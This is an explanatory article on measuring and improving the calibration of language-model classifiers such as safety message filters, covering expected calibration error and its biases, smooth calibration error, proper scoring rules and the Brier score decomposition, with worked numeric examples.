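# Calibration of language-model classifiers and training with the Brier score

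## Language models as classifiers and the meaning of calibration

A classifier assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes. Many text classifiers now use language models, which are neural networks trained on large amounts of text to predict missing or upcoming words. Such a classifier gives each class a probability, and users tend to treat the highest probability as the chance that the answer is right. Calibration is the agreement between these probabilities and how often each class turns out to be correct.

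Message filters are a common example. They check what a user writes to a chatbot, or what the chatbot writes back, against a policy. For *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) further trained a language model with 7 billion parameters on about three quarters of 13,997 labelled prompts and responses. The model's output begins with "safe" or "unsafe", and the probability of that first word is the filter's score.

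Suppose a filter of this kind marks a message "98% safe". The message either breaks the policy or does not, so inspecting it cannot show whether 98% was the right number. Weather forecasters have the same difficulty. *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field, cites the UK Met Office's explanation that over many days with a forecast 80% chance of rain, it should rain on about 80% of them. In the same sense, the filter's 98% is correct if 98% of all messages that get this score are safe.

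### Two routes from a language model to class probabilities

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a long list of numbers for each token, its hidden state. A last layer turns a hidden state into logits, the raw scores of the possible outputs. The softmax function then turns K logits into K positive numbers that sum to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

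Only the differences between logits matter, since adding the same amount to all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged. With two classes, a probability of 0.98 corresponds to a logit difference of about 3.9. The class with the highest probability is the prediction, and its probability is the confidence. The formula turns any logits into positive numbers that sum to 1, so it alone gives no reason to expect that these numbers match observed frequencies.

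One way to get class probabilities is to replace the model's vocabulary output with a classification head, a small layer with one logit per class. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) puts a special token in front of every input and multiplies that token's final hidden state by a matrix with one row per class. The matrix holds the only new parameters. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) still gives the same formula, with one added constant per class.

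BERT processes text in both directions, so a marker at the front can draw on the whole input. Most chat models process text from left to right, so each token can draw only on what came before it. Their classification heads therefore usually use the last token's representation. Yousefiramandi and Cooney (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification*, tried putting a trainable marker at the front of the input to a left-to-right model. On a patent task with five classes, it scored 0.30, barely above chance, compared with 0.85 for the last token.

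A head can also score candidate answers one at a time. In *Punching Above Their Weight*, Sood and Savelka (2026) run the model once for each possible answer, compute a single score each time, and apply the softmax across the scores. For models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, this method was 2 to 3% more accurate on five multiple-choice benchmarks than training the model to write the answer's letter. Above 3 billion parameters, they found no significant difference.

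The other route keeps the vocabulary output, which has one logit for every token the model can produce. A prompt asks for one of a few words, and the developer reads the logits of those words at the position where the answer begins. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, a study of nine message filters, apply the softmax to the label words alone:

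$$p(\text{safe}) = \frac{e^{z_{\text{safe}}}}{e^{z_{\text{safe}}} + e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}$$

The result is a label-token probability, though labels that span several tokens need a longer formula. This restricted softmax leaves out the rest of the vocabulary, which can hide how much probability the model puts on other tokens. If the model gives "safe" 0.49, "unsafe" 0.01 and other tokens the remaining 0.50, the formula still returns 0.98 for "safe". *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026) also uses the restricted softmax, but keeps the full-vocabulary probabilities as a control.

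Developers also differ in which tokens they count and which formula they use. *Granite Guardian* (2024) describes a filter that answers "Yes" or "No" and, for each word, adds up the probabilities of the most likely tokens that contain it, including variants in capitalization and spacing. Google's *ShieldGemma* (2024) adds two adjustable constants to its yes-or-no formula. The same model can therefore give a message different scores, and not all of them can be calibrated.

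Yousefiramandi and Cooney argue that a classification head has a structural advantage because it outputs a vector of calibrated probabilities, while the alternative generates text that needs further scoring. Their argument is weaker than it looks, because the further scoring is only one more softmax and they report calibration figures only for the head. On the five-class task, the head's confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 9.4 percentage points.

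### Fine-tuning and its loss

Both routes usually rely on supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the further training of a pretrained model on examples with the right label attached. Training adjusts the weights to lower the cross-entropy, the mean negative logarithm of the probability given to the right class:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(y_i \mid x_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is an input and $y_i$ is its label. An example adds 0.02 to the sum if the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.98, 0.69 if the probability is 0.5, and 3.9 if it is 0.02.

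With a head, the softmax inside the logarithm runs over the classes. With label tokens it normally runs over the whole vocabulary, and the loss then splits into two parts. Let m be the total probability on the label tokens and q the share of it that falls on the right label. The right token has probability mq, and

$$-\log(mq) = -\log m - \log q.$$

The first term falls as the model learns to answer in the required format, and the second falls as it learns to pick the right label. Once m is close to one, only the second term remains, which is the same cross-entropy that a classification head would minimise. What holds for cross-entropy on class probabilities therefore largely applies to label tokens too.

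Full fine-tuning updates every weight, which takes a great deal of memory in a large model. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, short for low-rank adaptation, freeze each pretrained weight matrix $W_0$ and train a correction made of two thin matrices:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

B has r columns and A has r rows, where r, the rank, is small. B starts at zero, so training begins from the unmodified model. Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two can be enough in GPT-3, where some matrices are 12,288 by 12,288. At rank two, the correction to a matrix of that size has about 49,000 trainable numbers, compared with 151 million in the full matrix. LoRA restricts how the weights can change, but it works with cross-entropy or any other loss.

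### The formal definition

Any test of calibration needs held-out data, labelled examples that played no part in training. A large network can learn to classify nearly all its training examples correctly, and its accuracy on them is a poor guide to new messages. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1,}$$

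where $\hat{Y}$ is the predicted class, Y the true class and $\hat{P}$ the confidence. Of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be right.

The probability on the left depends on the population of inputs. A filter that meets the condition on ordinary traffic may fail it once users start to disguise harmful requests, even if the filter hasn't changed.

Calibration also describes groups of cases rather than single cases. Suppose half of the messages with a score of 0.98 belong to a kind that is always safe, and the other half to a kind that is safe 96% of the time. Together they are safe 98% of the time, so the filter is calibrated at 0.98, even though the score is too low for the first kind and too high for the second. *Adaptive Cumulative Mass Calibration with Conformal Prediction* (2025) makes the general point that a classifier can satisfy even the strictest definition of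 calibration and still be far from the true probability on individual inputs.

### The chosen class, each class and the whole vector

Guo and colleagues' definition covers only the probability of the class the model chose. This is confidence calibration, which *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) describes as the most common form. It can miss important errors in the probabilities of the other classes. For example, a filter with the classes safe, harassment and dangerous might give each of 100 messages probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, respectively. If 80 of them are safe, 5 are harassment and 15 are dangerous, the confidence of 0.80 is exactly right, but dangerous messages are three times as frequent as the filter predicted.

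Classwise calibration rules this out. It requires, for each class i separately,

$$P(Y = i \mid S_i = s) = s,$$

where $S_i$ is the probability given to class i. Multiclass calibration is stricter still. Among all inputs that receive the same vector of probabilities $\mathbf{s}$, the classes must occur in just those proportions:

$$P(Y = i \mid \mathbf{S} = \mathbf{s}) = s_i \quad \text{for every class } i.$$

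A classifier that meets this condition is also classwise calibrated and confidence calibrated. Classwise calibration is usually considered stronger than confidence calibration, but it does not guarantee confidence calibration. Silva Filho and colleagues construct a three-class example with 40 cases in which the predictions are classwise calibrated, but only 7 of the 20 predictions made with confidence 0.4 are correct, instead of the 8 that confidence calibration requires.

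They also treat all three definitions as equivalent when there are just two classes. The classwise and multiclass definitions are then equivalent, but a classifier can meet the confidence definition without meeting the other two, because confidence calibration pools both answers. For example, suppose the filter assigns confidence 0.98 to 1,000 messages, marking 900 safe and 100 unsafe. If it is right about 891 of the 900 and 89 of the 100, it is right 98% of the time overall, which matches its confidence. But its "98% unsafe" predictions are right only 89% of the time.

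This matters when setting the threshold for blocking. If blocking a harmless message is four times as bad as letting a harmful one through, the rule from Silva Filho and colleagues is to block when the probability of "unsafe" exceeds 4/(4+1), or 0.8. This rule minimises expected loss when the probability of "unsafe" is calibrated, which confidence calibration does not ensure.

### Calibration, accuracy and discrimination

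Accuracy is the share of predictions that are right. Discrimination is how well the scores separate cases with different outcomes, whatever the scale of the scores. A classifier can do well on either measure and be badly calibrated, or the reverse. The example below uses two imaginary filters and 100 held-out messages, 90 of them safe.

| | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "safe" | 0.90 for every message | 0.60 for the 90 safe messages, 0.40 for the 10 unsafe ones |
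| Accuracy | 90% | 100% |
| Discrimination | none | perfect |
| Calibration | exact | confidence 0.60, accuracy 100% |

Filter A is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding which messages to block, and no rescaling can help because the filter gives every message the same score. Filter B makes no mistakes but is underconfident, meaning that its confidence is lower than its accuracy. Rescaling its scores so that 0.60 becomes 1 and 0.40 becomes 0 would correct this.

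### Reading a reliability diagram

A reliability diagram groups held-out predictions into bins by confidence, for instance ten bins of width 0.1. It plots each bin as a point, with average confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis. A calibrated classifier's points lie on the diagonal, apart from chance variation. Points below the diagonal show overconfidence, and points above it show underconfidence. If the predictions between 0.9 and 1.0 have an average confidence of 0.97 and an accuracy of 0.85, their point lies 0.12 below the diagonal.

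The same plot works for the probability of a single class, with the observed frequency of that class on the vertical axis. In this version, an overconfident classifier's points lie below the diagonal on the right and above it on the left, because its probabilities are too close to 0 or 1.

Silva Filho and colleagues reprint an early example, a table of 123 rain forecasts that Hallenbeck published in 1920. Rain followed 8 of the 15 forecasts between 40 and 49%, a rate of 53%, so that point lies above the diagonal. Rain followed 6 of the 18 forecasts between 30 and 39%, a rate of 33%, which is close to the diagonal. The two highest bins contain one forecast each. It rained both times, but a single day is too little data to estimate a frequency reliably.

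Guo and colleagues point out that the diagram does not show how many predictions fall in each bin, so a histogram of the confidences should appear next to it. Liu and colleagues include both. For three of the filters they plot (Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard), most predictions on a test set of user prompts have a confidence between 90 and 100%. The point at the right edge of each diagram therefore represents most of that filter's decisions, while the other points are based on far fewer messages.

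When a classifier is overconfident, a common correction is temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one number T, fitted on held-out data, before the softmax:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j/T}}$$

With T = 2, the filter's 98% becomes 87.5%, and its answer is still "safe".

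## Expected calibration error and its weaknesses

Every bin of a reliability diagram has a gap between confidence and accuracy. Expected calibration error (ECE) averages these gaps into one number, and most papers on calibration report it. With n held-out predictions in M bins, Guo and colleagues compute

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|,$$

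where $|B_m|$ is the number of predictions in bin m, acc is their accuracy and conf is their average confidence. Each gap counts in proportion to the number of predictions behind it.

Suppose a two-class filter judges 1,000 messages and uses only two levels of confidence:

| Confidence | Messages | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 800 | 760 | 0.95 | 0.03 |
| 0.80 | 200 | 120 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

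The filter's accuracy is 880 out of 1,000, or 0.88. Its ECE is 0.8 × 0.03 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.064, so its confidence is off by an average of 6.4 percentage points. The smaller group contributes 0.040 of that total. Both groups are overconfident, but because the formula uses absolute values, two underconfident groups with the same gaps would have the same ECE.

### A constant confidence with zero error

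Suppose a developer keeps all of this filter's decisions but replaces every confidence with 0.88. All 1,000 messages then fall into one bin, where confidence and accuracy are both 0.88, so the ECE drops to zero while accuracy stays the same.

Like Filter A earlier, the filter is now calibrated but less useful, because its confidence no longer separates reliable decisions from doubtful ones. If moderators have time to recheck 200 messages, they can use the original confidences to pick out the doubtful group, which contains 80 of the filter's 120 errors. With a constant confidence, they would have to choose messages at random and would find about 24 errors.

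Chidambaram and Ge (2024), in *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, tried this on a real image classifier. They estimated its accuracy on 10,000 images and used that number as the confidence for 40,000 others. The ECE fell from 9.42% to 0.18%, while temperature scaling lowered it only to 2.59%. Accuracy was 85.14% in all three cases. But the cross-entropy rose from 0.65 to 1.45 with the constant confidence, and fell to 0.57 with temperature scaling. Part of the rise comes from spreading the remaining probability evenly over the other classes.

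Chidambaram and Ge note that several influential papers, including early work on question answering with language models, report only ECE and accuracy. Readers can't tell from those two numbers whether a model gives every prediction the same confidence.

### What bins and sample size do to the estimate

The quantity that ECE is meant to estimate has no bins in it. It is the average distance between each confidence level p and the true accuracy at that level:

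$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,\bigl|P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) - p\bigr|\,\right]$$

Most real classifiers give nearly every message a different confidence, such as 0.9731, and one outcome is not enough to estimate a frequency. Grouping messages with similar confidence into bins solves this problem but introduces two errors with opposite effects.

Wide bins make the estimate too low, because overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel inside a bin. For example, a bin from 0.9 to 1.0 might hold 100 predictions at 0.91, of which 96 are right, and 100 at 0.99, of which 94 are right. Each group is off by 0.05, but the bin's average confidence and accuracy are both 0.95, so its gap is zero. Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning*, warn that an apparent improvement in ECE may be due to this cancellation. *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification* (2019)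 reports that ECE with 15 bins, a common choice, is too low for some combinations of model and dataset.

Narrow bins make the estimate too high, because each contains few predictions. Suppose a perfectly calibrated filter has 25 messages in a bin at confidence 0.9. The accuracy in that bin will typically differ from 0.9 by about 0.05 by chance. The absolute value makes every deviation positive, so these chance gaps add up across bins.

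*A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) gives the size of this effect for a version of ECE that squares the gaps. If a calibrated two-class model's scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the expected estimate with K equal-width bins and n predictions is about K/(6n), although the true value is zero. With 15 bins and 1,000 predictions, that is 0.0025, the square of a 5-percentage-point gap. The effect is smaller for a filter whose scores are mostly near 0 or 1, since its outcomes vary less.

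According to *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024), the best number of bins grows in proportion to the cube root of the sample size, and the bound on the bias shrinks in inverse proportion to it. Halving that bound therefore requires eight times as many labelled messages.

Small test sets can easily miss miscalibration. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2020) reports simulations in which detecting a calibration error of 2% required more than 10,000 examples. With fewer than 500 examples, a test could reliably detect only errors above 10%.

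The number of bins also affects calibration error estimates for language-model classifiers. Chatterjee and Barber estimated the error of four pretrained sentiment classifiers on samples of 100 to 10,000 Amazon reviews. Three of the classifiers were based on BERT or a smaller version of it, and one on a related model. They compared each estimate with a bias-corrected one from 50,000 reviews. With one bin for every 20 reviews, the estimates stayed too high as the samples grew. Ten bins worked well for two of the models and inconsistently for the other two. A developer who has only a small sample cannot tell whether ten bins will work well for their model.

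### Estimators with less bias

Chatterjee and Barber propose an estimate without bins. They sort the predictions by score, subtract each score from its outcome (1 or 0), multiply each difference by the next one in the list, and average the products. Chance deviations in two neighbouring outcomes are independent, so their products average to zero. A miscalibration shared by both neighbours tends to give their differences the same sign, which makes the average product positive. On the sentiment classifiers, this estimate was much closer to the reference value than the binned estimates were.

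In *V-ECE*, Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026) use separate data to find miscalibration and to measure it. They fit a correction to four fifths of the predictions and apply it to the remaining fifth. Where the correction raises a probability f, they record the outcome minus f, and where it lowers f, they record f minus the outcome. They average these differences, rotating which fifth is held out. A correction in the wrong direction lowers the average, so the expected result never exceeds the true calibration error. The method can also measure overconfidence and underconfidence separately.

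Berta and colleagues compared 17 estimators on two-class tasks that they built from real classifiers of tabular data so that the calibration error was known. Most of the estimators that used the same predictions for both steps overestimated the error in 69 to 98% of trials. The versions that used held-out predictions overestimated it in 13 to 34%.

Chatterjee and Barber restate a theorem that for any estimator and any sample size, there is some distribution of data on which the estimator's average result is far from the true value. Every method therefore has to assume that accuracy does not change sharply between neighbouring scores. This assumption is plausible for most classifiers, but the test data cannot prove it.

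### Maximum, equal-mass and classwise calibration error

Maximum calibration error replaces the weighted average with the largest gap in any bin:

$$\text{MCE} = \max_{m} \bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

The maximum calibration error of the 1,000-message filter is 0.20. Guo and colleagues suggest this measure for high-risk uses, where the worst case matters most. It is very sensitive to sparse bins. If the filter classified one more message, with confidence 0.55, and got it wrong, the maximum error would jump to 0.55, while the ECE would rise by less than 0.001.

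Equal-mass or adaptive calibration error changes where the bins begin and end. It sorts the predictions and cuts the list into R groups of equal size, so every gap has the same weight:

$$\frac{1}{R} \sum_{r=1}^{R} \bigl|\text{acc}(r) - \text{conf}(r)\bigr|$$

Equal-mass bins suit message filters, since ten equal-width bins would put most of the filters' predictions into the top bin and leave the others nearly empty. Roelofs and colleagues found that equal-mass bins consistently gave less biased estimates than equal-width bins in simulations based on ten image classifiers.

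Classwise calibration error covers the probabilities of all K classes. It bins the predictions separately for each class k and averages the results:

$$\frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_{bk}}{n}\,\bigl|\text{freq}(b,k) - \text{conf}(b,k)\bigr|$$

Here $n_{bk}$ is the number of predictions in bin b for class k, freq is the share of them whose true class is k, and conf is their average probability for that class. Nixon and colleagues call this static calibration error. Their adaptive calibration error also averages over classes and uses equal-mass bins.

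The earlier three-class filter's probability for its chosen class was exactly right, but its probabilities for the other two classes were each off by 0.10. Its ECE is therefore zero, while its classwise error is (0 + 0.10 + 0.10)/3, or about 0.067. *Beyond temperature scaling* (2019) describes the same difference in a real image classifier, which was nearly confidence calibrated after temperature scaling but far from classwise calibrated.

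With hundreds of classes, most of the predicted probabilities are close to zero, and their tiny calibration gaps dilute the large ones in the classwise average. Nixon and colleagues suggest leaving out probabilities below a threshold such as 0.01.

### Smooth calibration error

Theorists also object that a tiny change in a classifier's predictions can change its ECE greatly, even with unlimited data. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, give an example that can be adapted to a message filter. If half of all messages are unsafe and the filter gives every message a 0.5 probability of being unsafe, it is perfectly calibrated. Suppose the filter instead gives the safe messages a probability of 0.499 and the unsafe ones 0.501. None of the messages at 0.499 are unsafe and all of those at 0.501 are, so the ECE for the probability of being unsafe jumps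 from 0 to 0.499.

The expected calibration error depends on an arbitrary choice of how many bins to use. With an even number of equal-width bins, the edge at 0.5 separates the two groups and the error is 0.499, while with an odd number both groups fall in the middle bin and the error is zero.

Smooth calibration error replaces the bins with test functions. Let p be the predicted probability and y the outcome, 1 or 0. Then

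$$\text{smCE} = \max_{w}\, \bigl|\mathbb{E}[\,w(p)\,(y - p)\,]\bigr|,$$

where w can be any function with values between −1 and 1 that changes slowly, meaning that w(p) and w(p′) never differ by more than p and p′ do. Without this speed limit, the maximum would be the ECE. The best w would be 1 wherever the outcome is more frequent than predicted and −1 wherever it is less frequent, which makes every gap count as positive.

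In the example, such a function would have to jump from −1 to 1 between 0.499 and 0.501. The limit on its slope allows a change of only 0.002, so the smooth calibration error is ½ × 0.499 × 0.002, or about 0.0005. The tiny change in the predictions has therefore changed the measure only slightly. Gopalan and Hu prove in general that if the predictions move by an average of d, the smooth calibration error changes by at most 2d.

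For the 1,000-message filter, with confidence as p and correctness as y, the smooth calibration error is 0.064, the same as the ECE. Both groups are overconfident, so a constant w of −1 gives the largest value. If all 200 messages at 0.80 had been right, the ECE would still be 0.064, but the smooth calibration error would be only about 0.020. Because w can change by at most 0.18 between 0.80 and 0.98, the two opposite gaps would partly cancel. Gaps can still cancel under smooth calibration error, but how much they cancel depends on how close the scores are instead of on where a bin ends.

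The main theoretical advantage of smooth calibration error is its link to the distance from calibration, which *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2022) defines as the smallest average change to the predictions that would make them perfectly calibrated. Smooth calibration error is guaranteed to be small when this distance is small, and not too small when it is large. ECE can be large even when the distance is small, as the jump to 0.499 shows. The paper also shows how to compute smooth calibration error efficiently from a sample. These properties make it convenient for theorems about training losses.

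It says less about ECE itself. *Uniform convergence of the smooth calibration error* (2025) gives an upper bound on ECE for cases where the true frequency varies continuously with the score:

$$\text{ECE} \le \bigl(1 + 2\sqrt{2(1+L)}\bigr)\sqrt{2\,\text{smCE}}$$

L limits how fast the frequency can change. With L = 1 and a smooth calibration error of 0.02, the bound is 1, so it does not rule out any value. Smooth calibration error is also designed for two outcomes, and Gopalan and Hu note that it cannot be extended to many classes and still be estimated efficiently.

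The jumps in ECE may be rare in practice. *How Flawed Is ECE?* (Chidambaram, McSwiggen and colleagues, 2024) introduces a continuous version of ECE that adds random noise to the logits. On three standard image benchmarks, it gave nearly the same results as ordinary binned ECE. These results do not address the problem of constant confidence. In Chidambaram and Ge's experiment, a related smoothed measure also fell to 0.18%.

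### What to report with an ECE

An ECE is hard to interpret without the number of test examples, the number of bins and the binning method. Błasiok and colleagues recommend shifting the bin edges by a random amount and adding the average bin width to the result, which gives an upper bound on the distance from calibration. With ten equal-width bins, however, adding the bin width of 0.1 would raise an ECE of 0.064 to 0.164.

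A useful baseline is the ECE that a perfectly calibrated classifier with the same confidences would get by chance. A developer can estimate it by repeatedly simulating outcomes from the stated probabilities and recomputing the ECE. For the 1,000-message filter, the baseline is about 0.008, so most of the measured ECE of 0.064 reflects real miscalibration. A 95% interval for the filter's ECE, treating the group sizes as fixed, runs from about 0.046 to 0.082. For more complicated cases, *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* mentions bootstrapping, which recomputes a measure on random resamples of the test data, and *A Confidence Interval for the $\ell_2$ Expected Calibration Error* (2024) derives an interval for the version of ECE that squares the gaps.

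A reliability diagram and its histogram should accompany the expected calibration error. A filter that blocks messages above a threshold also needs a reliability diagram for the "unsafe" probability. Chidambaram and Ge advise always reporting the cross-entropy or the Brier score, the mean squared difference between probabilities and outcomes, because either one would have revealed the constant confidence in their experiment.

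## Proper scoring rules and the Brier score

ECE compares averages over groups of predictions, so a classifier that gives every prediction the same confidence can have an ECE of zero. A scoring rule assigns a penalty to each prediction, based on the probabilities the classifier gave a message and the message's correct class. Averaging these penalties over a test set requires no bins. Cross-entropy and the Brier score are both averages of this kind.

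### Proper and strictly proper rules

Some penalties reward forecasters for reporting probabilities they don't believe. Suppose a message has a 70% chance of being unsafe, and the penalty is the absolute difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 for unsafe, 0 for safe). For an honest forecast of 0.7, the penalty is 0.3 if the message is unsafe and 0.7 if it is safe, which averages 0.42. For a forecast of 1, the average penalty is only 0.30. Anyone who selected classifiers by this penalty would end up with ones that output probabilities of 0 and 1.

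A proper scoring rule has no such incentive. Write S(p, y) for the penalty on forecast p when the outcome is y, and q for the true probability. The rule is proper if

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}[S(q, y)] \le \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}[S(p, y)] \quad \text{for all } p \text{ and } q,$$

and strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when p = q. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, give the definition in this form. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, state it as a reward to maximise, and note that a proper rule encourages forecasters to be careful and honest.

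The error rate is proper but not strictly proper. For the message with a 70% chance of being unsafe, every forecast above 0.5 leads to the same answer and the same 30% chance of error, so a classifier gains nothing by reporting 0.7 instead of 0.99.

Squared error is strictly proper, and the proof takes two lines. The outcome is 1 with probability q and 0 otherwise, so

$$\mathbb{E}[(p-y)^2] = q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = p^2 - 2pq + q$$
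$$= (p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

The expected Brier score of a forecast $p$ is $(p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the true probability. The first term is zero when $p = q$ and positive otherwise. The second is the variance of the outcome, which no forecast can reduce. If a filter gives a message a probability of 0.98 when the true probability is 0.80, its expected score is 0.0324 + 0.16, or about 0.192. A forecast of 0.80 would have an expected score of 0.16.

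*Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) credits McCarthy with giving, in 1956, a general description of all proper scoring rules for a finite set of outcomes. It also describes how meteorologists, economists and psychologists took up the subject in the 1970s.

### The Brier score and its scales

Glenn Brier proposed his score for weather forecasts in 1950. For two classes, the usual formula is the mean squared difference between the probability of one class and the outcome:

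$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

The Brier score ranges from 0, when every forecast is certain and correct, to 1, when every forecast is certain and wrong. A forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25 whatever the outcome.

With K classes, the score adds up the squared differences for every class:

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(p_{ik} - y_{ik})^2$$

Here $y_{ik}$ is 1 for the right class and 0 for the others. This is Brier's original version, and it runs from 0 to 2, because a classifier that puts all its probability on a wrong class is off by 1 on that class and by 1 on the right class. With two classes, it gives twice the binary score. Ferrer and Ramos (2024), in *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities*, also divide by K, which brings the two-class score back to between 0 and 1.

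The same prediction can get very different scores under these conventions. If the three-class filter gives a dangerous message probabilities of 0.80 for safe, 0.15 for harassment and 0.05 for dangerous, the sum over classes is 0.64 + 0.0225 + 0.9025 = 1.565, and dividing by three gives 0.52. Some papers on language models score only the confidence in the chosen answer, comparing it with 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, which here gives 0.80² = 0.64. Brier scores from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers use the same formula.

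The Brier score also depends on the class mix. If 2% of messages are unsafe, a filter that gives every message a 0.02 probability of being unsafe gets a binary Brier score of 0.0196, which looks excellent even though the filter can't distinguish safe messages from unsafe ones. Ferrer and Ramos suggest dividing the score by that of the best constant forecast (0.02 in this example). A result near 1 means that the classifier's probabilities are about as good as the constant forecast, and a result above 1 means that they are worse.

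### The score as the cost of a decision

Ferrer and Ramos explain proper scoring rules, such as squared error, through decisions. Given a forecast and a loss for each kind of mistake, a decision-maker takes the action with the lowest expected loss. The forecast's score is the loss that results from that action once the outcome is known. This score is proper because no forecast gives a lower average loss than the true probability.

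For example, the earlier blocking rule weights one kind of error four times as heavily as the other and has a threshold of 0.8. The resulting loss is proper but not strictly proper, because forecasts of 0.85 and 0.98 both lead to a block and so receive the same loss. A strictly proper score must cover all possible thresholds.

Let blocking a harmless message cost t, and let missing an unsafe one cost 1 − t. The best decision is then to block when p is above t, and t = 0.8 gives the four-to-one ratio again. If the message is unsafe, the filter pays for every threshold above p. If it is safe, the filter pays for every threshold below p. Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, the costs are

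$$\int_p^1 (1-t)\,dt = \frac{(1-p)^2}{2} \quad \text{(unsafe)}, \qquad \int_0^p t\,dt = \frac{p^2}{2} \quad \text{(safe)}.$$

Doubling these losses gives the squared error exactly, so the binary Brier score is twice the average loss from decisions based on the forecasts, with every decision threshold weighted equally.

A forecast with a better Brier score can lead to a worse decision at a particular threshold. Suppose blocking a safe message has a loss of 4 and letting an unsafe one through has a loss of 1, so a filter blocks messages when the forecast probability that they are unsafe is above 0.8. For a group of messages that is unsafe 70% of the time, a forecast of 0.82 has an expected Brier score of 0.224, and a forecast of 0.50 has 0.25. But with the forecast of 0.82, the filter blocks these messages, at an expected loss of 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 each, while with the forecast of 0.50 it lets them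 through, at an expected loss of 0.7. When the threshold is known and will not change, measuring the loss at that threshold is more informative. The Brier score is more useful when several people will use the probabilities for different purposes.

### Calibration and refinement

The two-line proof also works for groups of predictions. Put all predictions with the same probability $p_g$ into one group, and let $f_g$ be the observed frequency of the outcome in that group. The average squared error in the group is $(p_g - f_g)^2 + f_g(1 - f_g)$, by the same algebra with $f_g$ in place of q. Weighting each group by its share of the predictions gives

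$$\text{BS} = \underbrace{\sum_g \frac{n_g}{n}(p_g - f_g)^2}_{\text{calibration}} + \underbrace{\sum_g \frac{n_g}{n} f_g(1-f_g)}_{\text{refinement}}.$$

The calibration term, which weather forecasters call reliability, is the mean squared gap between predicted probability and observed frequency on a reliability diagram. The refinement term is the uncertainty that remains within the groups. It is low when nearly all the messages in each group have the same outcome, and it depends only on how the classifier groups the messages, not on the probabilities it assigns to the groups.

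Refinement splits further. The total variance of the outcomes equals the average variance within groups plus the variance between them, so with an overall frequency of $\bar f$,

$$\text{refinement} = \underbrace{\bar f(1-\bar f)}_{\text{outcome variance}} - \underbrace{\sum_g \frac{n_g}{n}(f_g - \bar f)^2}_{\text{resolution}}.$$

Resolution, a form of discrimination, measures how far the groups' frequencies are from the average. A classifier that puts every message in the same group has zero resolution.

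For the 1,000-message filter, take the outcome to be whether the answer is right. The filter was right on 95% of the 800 messages at confidence 0.98 and on 60% of the 200 at 0.80. The calibration term is

$$0.8 \times 0.03^2 + 0.2 \times 0.20^2 = 0.0087,$$

and the refinement term is

$$0.8 \times 0.95 \times 0.05 + 0.2 \times 0.60 \times 0.40 = 0.0860.$$

The Brier score is the sum of the calibration and refinement terms, 0.0947. The outcome variance is 0.88 × 0.12 = 0.1056, and subtracting a resolution of 0.0196 gives the same refinement, 0.0860. Because the calibration term squares the gaps, the 200 doubtful messages account for 92% of it, compared with 63% of the ECE.

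The table compares this filter with two variants that make the same decisions. One uses a constant confidence, and the other corrects each group's confidence to match that group's accuracy.

| Confidences | ECE | Calibration | Refinement | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 and 0.80 (original) | 0.064 | 0.0087 | 0.0860 | 0.0947 |
| 0.88 for every message | 0 | 0 | 0.1056 | 0.1056 |
| 0.95 and 0.60 (corrected) | 0 | 0 | 0.0860 | 0.0860 |

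The constant confidence has the worst Brier score despite its perfect ECE. Even the original filter, which has a calibration error, has a better Brier score. A lower Brier score therefore doesn't always mean better calibration, because a gain in resolution can outweigh a loss in calibration.

With 1,000 messages, the 95% interval around the original filter's Brier score is about ±0.015, which is larger than the 0.011 difference between its score and the constant version's. But both versions score the same messages, and most of the chance variation affects them equally. The interval for the difference runs from about 0.008 to 0.014, so the original is clearly better. Comparing classifiers message by message can detect much smaller differences than comparing their separate intervals.

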